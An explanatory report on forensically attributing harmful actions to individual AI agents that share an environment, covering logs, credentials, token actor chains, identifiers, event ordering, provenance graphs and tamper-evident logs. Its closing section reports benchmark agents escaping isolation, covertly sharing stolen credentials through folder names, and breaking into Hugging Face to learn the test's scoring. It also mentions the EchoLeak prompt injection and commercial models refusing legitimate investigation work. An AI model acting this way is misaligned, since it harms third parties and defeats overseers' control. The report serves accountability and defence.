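# Attributing harmful actions to specific agents in a shared environment

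## What does it mean to attribute an action to one agent among several?

Attributing an act means establishing who or what carried it out, as detectives do with burglaries and security analysts do with computer intrusions. Investigators now have to attribute acts to software too, because AI systems send email, run commands and make purchases with little supervision. An AI agent is a trained model running in a loop with tools. It receives a task, chooses an action such as a database command, reads the result and chooses again. If only one agent has access to a system, an investigator who has ruled out people and ordinary programs knows that the agent caused the harm. If several agents share the system, exchange messages and log in with the same password, it can be hard to tell which of them caused the damage, even when the damage is obvious. In July 2026, roughly 700 agents in an OpenAI security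 test, running on two models, took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI had not intended, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry, and OpenAI's own technical report.

The *model* is the trained network that picks each action. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and records its steps. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task. A thousand runs of the same model can happen at once, each with its own task and normally without access to the others' memory. The *operator* is the person or organisation that starts and controls the agent. The *developer* trained the model and is often a different company from the operator.

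### Five answers to "which agent?"

Suppose an agent sends a customer a false invoice. An investigator could correctly attribute the action to any or all of the following: the mail account the invoice came from, the run that began at 9.14 that morning, the model, the accounting firm that deployed the model, and the company that trained it.

The account is the easiest to find, since almost every system records logins, but it often does little to identify the agent. As *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out, user accounts only separate the AI systems of different users, so they can't distinguish between ten agents working for one user. An internet address may be no better at identifying a single agent, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). "Account" can also mean either the agent's login on the system where it acts or the customer account its operator usually has with a vendor,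 the company that hosts the model. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) define agent attribution as finding the operator behind an observed interaction, and in practice they look for the customer account. They describe this as difficult because the victim sees the harmful acts and the network traffic but none of the calls to the model, while the vendor has those calls and the customer's account but cannot see what the agent did outside the vendor's systems.

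The run is the smallest unit that an investigator would usually call an agent. Other writers use "instance", "session" or "thread" to mean roughly the same thing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances, so that an investigator can trace the actions of otherwise identical agents separately. A system that identifies its runs this way can also restrict one without affecting the others, much as an operating system can restrict a single program.

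An investigator who knows which model was involved knows something about how such agents tend to behave, but not which copy acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. A home assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. They consult a service that runs on another company's model, and some small open-source agents probe the router. Three months later the FBI calls because an AI somewhere in the chain used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection. It is unclear whether the Claudes are one actor or eighteen. It is similarly unclear what Anthropic's efforts to make Claude behave well apply to, since "Claude" could mean the base model, each customised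 deployment or each conversation.

Operators and developers are people and firms, so contracts, billing records and deployment settings matter more here than commands. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an AI's act to a human principal "thin" identity. Governments notice this part of the problem first. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that investigators must determine both which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted.

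An answer at one level seldom gives the answer at the next, because many operators use the same model and a single agent may draw on several models. Different parties also hold different evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI financial adviser that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it can compare logs, prompts and tool calls but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause, with much lower confidence.

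### Performing, causing and answering

Fully identifying an agent still leaves open what it is supposed to have done. Suppose a company runs three agents on its servers: a planning agent that divides up the work, a database agent that changes customer records, and a storage agent that clears out old files. All three log in through one service account, which is a login for software rather than a particular person. On Monday the storage agent removes the only backup to free some space. On Tuesday the planning agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and tells the database agent to delete it. At 02:14 the database agent does so, and the customer records are permanently lost. The database's log records the time, the command and the name of the service account.

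*Who performed the act?* An agent performs an act by issuing the command that carries it out, so the database agent performed this one, or more exactly, its run that night did. The planning agent performed a different act, sending a message. The database log cannot show which agent issued the command, because all three appear in it under one name. The harness's transcripts, its step-by-step records of each run, could show this if one of them contains that command at 02:14. A record of which process opened the connection would also help.

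*Whose act caused the harm?* The harm is the permanent loss of the records, and a common test counts an act as a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. Without the database agent's command, the records would still exist. Without the planning agent's order, the database agent would presumably have left them alone. With the backup in place, the deletion would have caused only an hour's outage. All three acts pass the test, although only one was the deletion. This question also requires different evidence. An investigator would want the messages between the agents, proof that the lost backup would have restored the data, and repeated runs of the database agent from the same state without the planning agent's order. If the backup was already corrupt, the storage agent's act no longer counts as a cause, even though its behavior was the same. Formal definitions of cause deal with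 harder cases, such as two acts that were each sufficient for the harm.

Attributing an action can mean deciding which people or companies are responsible for it. The company let three agents share one login with permission to delete. An employee may have written the rule for clearing old files, and the developer may have known that the model confuses test systems with live ones. Permission settings, written instructions, contracts and earlier warnings are relevant evidence, but assigning responsibility also requires a legal or moral standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection to the outcome, some ability to foresee it, and freedom to act otherwise.

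English uses the word "responsible" for all of these questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated its several senses in a story, published in 1968, about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. Deborah Johnson, in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, sorts Hart's uses of the word into four. The captain had a duty to his passengers (role responsibility), and his drinking led to the loss (causal responsibility), though he blamed the winter storms. Doctors thought him sane enough to control his actions (capacity responsibility), and the courts held him to account (liability responsibility). Someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. A driver who runs a stop sign during a heart attack causes a collision without being to blame, and under strict liability a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that it did everything possible to avoid. In Hart's story it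 is clear which captain was drunk, but when several agents share an environment, the first question is which one acted. Performing an action therefore needs to be considered separately from causing harm and being liable for it.

It can be easy to tell who is responsible for an action even when it is hard to tell which agent performed it. If one company operates all three agents, its customers need not care which of them sent the command. But if the planning agent belongs to an outside contractor, the company's claim against the contractor depends on the messages between the agents, and a log that shows only the shared account is nearly useless. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a collection of case studies, finds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility is spread thinly across owners, users and designers.

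Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands, and it predates AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia's standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, three of whom eventually died as a result. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and neglected accident reports all contributed, and the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person.

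*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to assign accountability to roles or system owners in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. This works among parties who have agreed to it but does little against a stranger who hides behind an agent. For such cases, *FALC* (2026), a framework for AI forensics, links liability to causation. Under this framework, an investigator can attribute a system's malicious act to a person only after finding what made the system act.

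### How strong is the evidence?

Evidence about who performed an act is usually a matter of degree. Forensic scientists express its strength as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, apply the idea to AI suspects when they ask how likely a suspect system would be to make the observed decisions, compared with other models. The ratio then changes the odds that an investigator held before seeing the evidence:

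posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the transcripts in the database case are missing. Three agents share the account, and without evidence to distinguish them, the prior odds that the database agent sent the command are 1 to 2. The logged command includes an option that skips the request for confirmation. In older records, the database agent used this option in 40 per cent of its deletions, and the other two agents used it in 1 per cent of theirs. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.01 = 40. The posterior odds are therefore 1/2 × 40 = 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95 per cent.

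If the database agent's run shares the account with 999 others that use the option 1 per cent of the time, its prior odds fall to 1 to 999. The posterior odds are then 40 to 999, a probability of about 4 per cent. The same arithmetic applies when firearms examiners search large databases. In an example from *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, a gun with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 has odds of only about 1 to 10 if it is one of 100,000 guns that were initially equally likely.

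Attribution depends as much on which suspects are being compared as on how many there are. A habit of phrasing might be a thousand times more probable from one model than from another, which would be strong evidence about which model acted. But two runs of the same model, with the same harness and similar instructions, would be about equally likely to show that habit, so it would provide almost no evidence about which run acted.

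A large ratio also invites the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example, the evidence is 40 times more probable if the database agent sent the command, but this doesn't mean the agent is 40 times more likely than not to have sent it, as the case with 1,000 runs shows. In *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to explain this in their reports and leaves the final judgement to the court. The Regulator also wants experts to distinguish between where a trace came from, what someone did, and whether it was an offence. Similarly, showing that a command came from a certain run does not establish fault.

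### What an attribution is for

How precise an attribution must be depends on what it will be used for. Herbert Lin makes this point in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* about cyberattacks, which can be attributed to a machine, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible.

Stopping an agent is the most urgent purpose of attribution and often requires the least information. The company can disable the service account without knowing which agent sent the command, but this halts all three agents. If the agent belongs to a stranger, the victim needs outside help. A vendor that has identified the deployment can warn its operator, or slow the deployment down or shut it off, as Chocron and colleagues propose.

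To repair the system, engineers need to know what caused the deletion more than which agent to blame. Separate logins, a second backup and a confirmation step before deletions would all make a repeat less likely, whichever agent sent the command. But if the engineers never learn that the planning agent mistook the live database for a test copy, they will leave that fault in place.

Liability for an agent's act requires tracing the act to a person or company. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability for legally consequential acts as a reliable path from an agent's act to a definite legal principal, with due process controlling who may follow it. On this view, public reputation can deter bad conduct but does not compensate a victim.

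Arbel and colleagues want to go further and hold agents themselves liable, because operators cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do. That would require what they call "thick" identity, a way to pick out AI actors with stable and coherent goals. They compare the problem to a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied when either one gets her way, only penalizing both will work. Some legal scholars doubt the proposal's assumption that agents respond to legal penalties as goal-seeking actors would. The proposal also cannot always treat a single run as the agent to hold liable, because a run that has already ended cannot be penalized.

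Judging a model requires estimating how it would behave if the situation recurred, and a single run is only one sample of that behavior. If the database agent was instructed to obey the planning agent, the fact that it sent the command may be only weak evidence against its model. The planning agent's mistake is stronger evidence about its own model if the mistake recurs in re-runs where the two databases have clear and different names.

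## What can logs and credentials show about who acted?

When the records are good, an investigator can trace a command to the run that issued it by matching entries from several logs, which are time-ordered records that systems keep of events such as logins, commands and network requests. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026), a blog post on incident response, describes the method security teams are used to. They go from the user account to the device, then to the device's process tree, which shows which running program started which, and then to a file and a timestamp. The post says this method starts to fail when autonomous AI systems carry out a business's operations. Whether it fails for a particular command depends largely on what each system recorded and on whether the agents had separate credentials.

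### One tool call and its traces

The database agent's model deleted the customer records at 02:14 indirectly, by writing a tool call, a short structured text that specifies a program and the command to pass to it. The harness read this text, gave the call an identifier, saved both in the run's transcript and started the program. The operating system created a process for the program and, if the company had switched on auditing, recorded the process's number, its parent and its user account. The process then opened a network connection and logged in with the service account's password. The database checked the password, carried out the command and added a line to its own log. The harness saved the database's reply in the transcript under the same call identifier.

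With good records, the investigator would find something like this:

| Place | Entry for 02:14 | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Database agent, run 19, call 83: delete command, sent through process 4127 | Whether the command reached the database |
| Operating system | Process 4127, started by the harness, opened a connection from port 51844 | What the command was |
| Network | Encrypted traffic from port 51844 to the database server | What the traffic contained |
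| Database | Service account, connected from port 51844, deleted the customer records | Which agent used the account |

The database entry names only the shared account, but it includes a port number. The operating system's entry links that port to process 4127, and the harness's entry links the process to call 83 in run 19. Port and process numbers are eventually reused, so the times in the three entries also have to agree.

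Ordinary engineering choices can break these links. Many companies send database commands through a connection pool, a program that keeps a few connections open and shares them among all users. The port in the database log then belongs to the pool. If the harness runs every agent's tools inside a single process, the operating system's log shows the same process number for all three agents. Network captures seldom supply the missing information, because most traffic is encrypted. Gruber and Hilgert report in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that, in an earlier forensic study of Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, captured traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers but not the messages.

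A delete command that appears in the transcript but not in the database log may have failed before reaching the database. A deletion in the database log with no matching tool call in the transcript suggests that a person or another program made it, or that a transcript is missing. If an outside vendor hosts the model, the vendor's logs can provide another check on the transcript. Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep the input, output, time, session and account of every model call for a limited period.

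### Where a shared credential ends the trail

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is acting, but it proves only that the caller had it. The account name that the three agents share therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also involved a shared credential.

Companies can give each agent its own credential, or better, give each run a token that expires when the run ends. Suppose the database log now shows the database agent's own credential. If the storage agent had sent the command, it would first have needed to obtain that credential, and the investigator puts the chance of this at 1 in 500. The likelihood ratio favoring the database agent over the storage agent is then about 500. It would be far lower if the agents could read each other's files, because many tokens are bearer tokens,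 which work for anyone who holds them.

Separate credentials still do not show on whose behalf an agent acted. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password, has an extension that can record this. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another before it calls the next service, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates an employee, the service that receives the token cannot tell the agent from the employee. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the employee and the agent.

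The agent's name goes into a field called "act", for actor. Suppose an employee, Dana, authorises a job, the planning agent takes it on, and the planning agent passes it to the database agent. Leaving out expiry times and other details, the token would contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "database-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) identifies the person whose authority the token carries. The database agent is the current actor, and the planning agent, nested one level deeper, is an earlier one. A longer chain would add more levels, with the earliest actor in the innermost.

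An investigator should be careful with the inner names. The standard requires a service to decide whether to grant access using only the outer fields and the current actor; the earlier actors are informational. A service could therefore accept a token with a wrong history without detecting the error. The standard also lets the server that issues tokens decide whether to name an actor at all, and a program that submits only Dana's token, with none for the agent, can only get an impersonation token back. Even a complete and accurate token helps little if the database logs only "dana@example.com".

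Several groups are now trying to close these gaps. In the draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving or checking the chain across successive exchanges. They propose six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. McGuinness's draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token represent the actor differently. It would require every token to record separately which software registration requested access, who authorised it and which actor is using it.

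*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST (2026) asked for public comments by 2 April on matters including audits and non-repudiation, which means making it hard for a party to deny its own act later.

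All of these schemes record who passed on permission, which may differ from who gave the instruction. If the database agent already had permission to delete and the planning agent only sent it a message, no tokens were exchanged. The database agent's token would then be accurate but would not name the planning agent.

### Identifiers that travel with an agent

Each OAuth token is also tied to a single service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a token cannot link an agent's activity at a bank to its activity at a telephone company, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. One response is to give each agent an identifier that it shows to every service it uses.

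*IDs for AI Systems* describes an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance, or run. It comes with other information, such as links to the instances that created this one and those it has created. The paper's example is an agent that makes scam calls through sub-agents, some of them hosted by different companies. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call record. When victims complain, the police follow the links from a sub-agent to the original agent and its user. Police could often find that agent and user by tracing internet addresses instead, so according to the paper, the identifiers would save time in this case but might not make anything new possible. Users can break the links, for example by copying text from one session into a new one by hand.

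An identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it. In Arbel and colleagues' hypothetical case of the home assistant, the network logs show an agent that calls itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Any program could send that text, and even if the name is accurate, it doesn't show whether Anthropic, a customer or some other company's agent was behind the intrusion. A secure scheme has to stop attackers from altering an identifier in transit, forging one in a company's name, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures help prevent all three, but the signed information can still be wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that too much trust in weak identifiers could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves, and says identifiers should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

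Some schemes for identifying agents are already at the specification stage. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open system that ties an agent's name to a web domain, a certificate and a public record of registrations. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, accepted the project on 10 November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The example name consists of a domain and a version number, so many runs could presumably share it. In June, China released a national standard for connecting agents that includes a unified framework for managing their identities, as Cao reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026).

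The main objection to identifiers is that they also track people. *IDs for AI Systems* compares them to browser cookies because businesses could record an identifier each time they meet it and learn a lot about the user behind a long-running agent. A leaked database could connect agents to their users, and a government could demand the same information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and endanger people.

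The usual reply is that an agent can be traceable without being publicly identified. An intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, written by the builders of a separate Chinese identity system planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, describes a version with two intermediaries. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center can link an agent to a pseudonym but not to a name. Businesses that deal with the agent have neither piece of information. To identify the person, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to disclose what they know.

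This answers the objection about businesses better than the one about governments. The builders acknowledge that the separation is organisational rather than mathematical, and that a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system. They argue that having to ask two agencies at least leaves a record of the request. They also admit that the named person may be a front for someone else.

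Privacy also depends on how often an agent has to identify itself, which can be once per session, at every call to a service, or in every message. More frequent identification ties more acts to the agent but makes it easier for a service to build a history of its actions. The Chinese system identifies agents at each call to services that require identification.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace a harmful agent without constant identification. An authorised body places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, and the model's vendor searches its logs from a narrow period for that text. The method does not work on agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own hardware, because no vendor has logs to search.

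### Which event came first?

An investigator who has linked each entry to an agent still needs to put the entries in order, and timestamps can be wrong because computer clocks drift. Suppose the clock on the planning agent's machine is five seconds fast. The planning agent sends its order at 02:14:05 but logs it at 02:14:10. The database, whose clock is right, records the deletion at 02:14:08. When the entries are sorted by time, the database agent appears to have deleted the records two seconds before receiving the order, which would clear the planning agent.

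If every clock is within *e* seconds of the true time, two timestamps reliably show the order of events only when they are more than 2*e* apart. With errors of up to five seconds, they must be more than ten seconds apart. The removal of the backup on Monday clearly came before the deletion on Tuesday, but the timestamps cannot show the order of events within those few seconds at 02:14.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) how to order many events without relying on clocks at all. He defined a relation, "happened before", by three rules:

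1. If *a* and *b* occur in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* happened before *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* happened before *b*.
3. If *a* happened before *b* and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

Events that these rules leave unordered are called concurrent, even if a perfect clock would show one of them to be earlier.

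By the second rule, the planning agent's order happened before the database agent received it. The order appears above the tool call in the database agent's transcript, so by the first rule, the agent received the order before making the call. The call is itself a message to the database, and the deletion followed its arrival. By the third rule, the order therefore happened before the deletion regardless of the timestamps, which resolves the confusion over the fast clock. This means the order could have influenced the deletion, but it doesn't prove that it did, since the database agent might have deleted the records anyway. If the order had not happened before the deletion, it could not have been a cause of it.

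Distributed tracing, which Google described in its 2010 paper on a system called Dapper, records a similar structure. Each job gets a trace identifier, and each operation within it gets a span identifier along with the identifier of the operation that started it. The planning agent's work might be span 1, its message to the database agent span 2 with parent 1, and the delete command span 3 with parent 2. An investigator who searches for the trace identifier finds all three and can draw the tree without comparing clocks. But every program along the way has to pass the identifiers on, and an agent that writes its own script to reach the database may leave them out. Most tracing systems also accept whatever identifier the caller supplies, because they were designed to find faults among cooperating programs.

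### Working backwards from a damaged file

Often the investigator starts with the damage and has no suspect. Samuel King and Peter Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003) describes BackTracker, a tool for this situation. It records which processes start other processes and which files each process reads or writes. The investigator picks a suspicious file, and BackTracker works back through these events to build what researchers now call a provenance graph, which shows how processes, files and connections could have affected one another. It starts with the suspicious file and adds anything that could have affected an item already in the graph, ignoring effects that came too late to have influenced that file.

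Suppose two agents, A and B, work on one machine, each in its own process. At 10:04 someone's price list turns into a column of zeros. The log contains six relevant events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:58 | Agent A reads the price list |
| 10:01 | Agent B writes a script |
| 10:02 | Agent B starts process 77 |
| 10:03 | Process 77 reads the script |
| 10:04 | Process 77 overwrites the price list |
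| 10:05 | Agent A edits the script |

The search starts at the price list and adds process 77 to the graph, because process 77 wrote to the list at 10:04. Two things affected process 77 before then: agent B, which started it at 10:02, and the script, which it read at 10:03. Agent B had written the script at 10:01. Agent A edited the script at 10:05, too late to affect what process 77 had read, and agent A's earlier reading of the price list did not change the list. The search therefore leaves only agent B. An investigator who had checked only who last changed the script would have blamed agent A.

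The search could continue, and if agent B had read a message from agent A at 10:00, agent A would be added to the graph after all. Agent A would be a possible influence on the act, but agent B would still be the one who performed it.

These graphs can become enormous. A program that runs for weeks may read thousands of files and write thousands more. The operating system's log does not show which input affected which output, so the graph has to link every output to everything the program read earlier. Researchers call this the dependency explosion. If a harness has read 2,000 files by the time it damages one, the graph includes all 2,000, every process that wrote to them, and whatever those processes had read.

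One remedy is to divide a long-running program into smaller units. Many such programs spend their time in a loop that handles one request after another. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013), Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu treated each pass through the loop as a unit with its own inputs and outputs. Some other systems follow individual pieces of data through a program, which is more precise but slows the program down. Others rank the connections by how unusual they are, but may miss an attack that looks routine.

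A harness already divides its work into runs and tool calls, so separating the agents that share it should be fairly easy. Dividing up a single run is harder. The model receives much of the run's history each time it chooses an action, so a sentence it read on a web page in the first minute can affect a command an hour later. Treating each tool call as a separate unit would omit that connection from the graph.

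### Can the records themselves be trusted?

Everything so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs. An agent that can run commands on a machine can often edit files there, possibly including its own transcript. The most useful protection is to send each entry straight to a separate machine where the agent can add entries but cannot change or delete them. King and Chen placed their recorder beneath the operating system under investigation, so that an intruder who controlled that system could not easily switch off the recorder.

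After collecting evidence, investigators keep a chain of custody, a written account of who took it, when, and who has held it since. They usually also calculate a hash of each disk copy. A hash is a short string that a mathematical function computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. If an expert later recalculates the hash and gets the same result, the copy has not changed.

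The same function can protect a log while it is still growing. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here is a chain with three entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:05 Planning agent orders deletion | 0000 | 7c1e |
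| 2 | 02:14:08 Database agent deletes records | 7c1e | b960 |
| 3 | 02:20:00 Storage agent starts clean-up | b960 | 41da |

Suppose someone changes "Database agent" in entry 2 to "Storage agent". The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, e3f7. Entry 3 still contains b960, so anyone who checks the chain will find the break. A careful forger would also recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3 to make the chain look consistent. But the final hash would no longer be 41da, so someone outside the system who had kept a copy of that value could detect the change. The outside copy is also needed to detect the removal of entry 3, because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain.

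A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or reveal an event that never entered the log. If the harness mistakenly recorded the storage agent as the author of the delete command, the chain would preserve the mistake. A digital signature shows only that someone used a certain key to sign the entry, and the key may have been stolen. For these reasons, an investigator gains more from two logs that different parties control than from one well-protected log. With two logs, an agent that misled the harness would also have to change the database's records to match.

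### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

Until 2026, investigators had little published evidence about what they could recover from a working agent. Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own machines and control through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can send email, run commands, schedule tasks for itself and start sub-agents.

Researchers installed the assistant OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine and carried out a series of actions, from set-up to ordinary requests, copying the entire disk after each one. They compared each copy with the one before to see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They also read OpenClaw's source code to find out where it stores data, and checked the contents of the changed files against what they had asked the assistant to do.

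They sort the traces into five classes:

| Class | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model's recorded reasoning, changes of model during a session |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, permissions, credentials, files that describe the agent's persona |
| Knowledge | Daily notes, long-term memory, the user's profile |
| Communication | Messages, attachments, the channels they came through |
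| Actions | Tool calls and their results, scheduled tasks, records of sub-agents |

Session transcripts proved the richest source, since they contain messages, reasoning and tool calls together. Each tool call has an identifier that also appears in the runtime log, next to the identifier of the run. An investigator can therefore check the transcript against the log, and a call that appears only in the log may mean that someone has edited the transcript. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so the investigator has little time to make this comparison. Transcripts last longer, and when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file.

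When the main agent starts a sub-agent, the main agent's instructions appear in the sub-agent's transcript under the label "user", exactly as a person's would, so an investigator could easily blame the wrong party. To find out who gave the instructions, the investigator has to look up which session started the sub-agent. OpenClaw keeps a separate list of sub-agents, but by default it removes each entry within an hour of creating it.

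The study also found that the same input can leave different traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. They could not make it behave identically from run to run, even when they held fixed everything they could control. They give three reasons: the model generates text partly at random, the harness assembles the model's input from memory files that keep changing, and outside services may return different results each time.

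Forensic examiners normally learn what traces a program leaves and then look for them, which is less reliable when the traces vary between runs. A missing scheduled task, for example, does not show that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings, credentials and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, so they are safer to rely on than the agent's notes or its choice of tools. Even a complete copy of an agent's inputs might not be enough to settle on a single explanation of what it did.

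The recorded reasoning may include the agent's reason for choosing a command. But several vendors now return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite research in which models often left out what had influenced their answers. It is better to treat the reasoning as the agent's account of its own conduct and check it against the tool calls.

The study covered one program on one operating system and left out memory and network traffic. Its five classes also fit the traces that other researchers had found in AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app, although Gruber and Hilgert checked this only from publications.

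### What developers and operators should keep

OpenClaw's 24-hour limit shows how much depends on decisions made before the incident. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends activity logs partly for this reason, and notes that investigators may need to combine several agents' logs if one agent continues another's work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed list of what to keep, drawing on how industries such as aviation investigate accidents.

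They ask developers and the companies that deploy agents to store by default everything that goes into and comes out of the model, including instructions, web pages it read, its reasoning and its actions. They ask for the same records from the harness and from any filters or second models that check the first one's work. Each entry needs a time, a session identifier, an anonymised user identifier and the name of the component that produced it. Without these, an investigator could have everything an agent wrote but not know which run it came from.

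Under the framework, developers should also record information that a transcript may not contain. This includes the exact version of the model and the harness, what changed between versions, and settings such as the random seed, which an investigator would need to re-create the incident. For each tool, developers should record its errors and its state before, during and after the agent used it. They should also record whether the agent got access through the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created for itself. In the database case, this record of access would have revealed the shared login before anyone opened a log.

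Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described what could happen but not why the assistant obeyed. To find that out, investigators would need the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the design of Microsoft's filters.

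Complete logs contain a lot of private information, so the framework separates what goes into an incident report from what a company only keeps. A report can include a shortened log with personal details removed, and investigators of a serious incident can ask for the rest. Some laws require companies to keep logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a limited period by default, and for longer when an investigation begins or when agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

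As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. A company that discovers a harmful act after six weeks may therefore have its own database log intact but find that the vendor has already deleted its records of the matching model calls.

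## How was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face traced to individual agents?

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a log of the attackers' actions, and OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents that carried them out. At first, neither company knew that the other had matching records.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on several models, including an internal research model and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server, which ran Artifactory. Agents discovered that they could leave messages on the server by writing them as folder names, and they used these to share passwords and methods of attack.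 Between 10 and 13 July, many of the agents helped break into Hugging Face's systems, mostly in the hope of learning how ExploitGym scored answers.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the attackers' actions contained more than 17,000 events. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from this log, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines.

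Hugging Face could tell from the log what the attackers had done, but not who they were. It attributed the whole campaign to one "autonomous agent framework", apparently built on a harness for security research, that worked through many short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which model was behind the attack, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an unrestricted open-weight model. Neither was right, because the attack came from OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI was testing with safeguards deliberately reduced.

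OpenAI's report helps explain why hundreds of agents could look like one attacker. Agents posted stolen credentials on the message board, so requests from different agents reached Hugging Face under the same accounts. Some requests came through a sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. On Hugging Face's compromised servers, a small program fetched new commands every five seconds from a file in a public dataset and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The servers' own records showed that program but not which agent had written the command file. One run read four files of stolen results from the dataset without connecting to the compromised servers.

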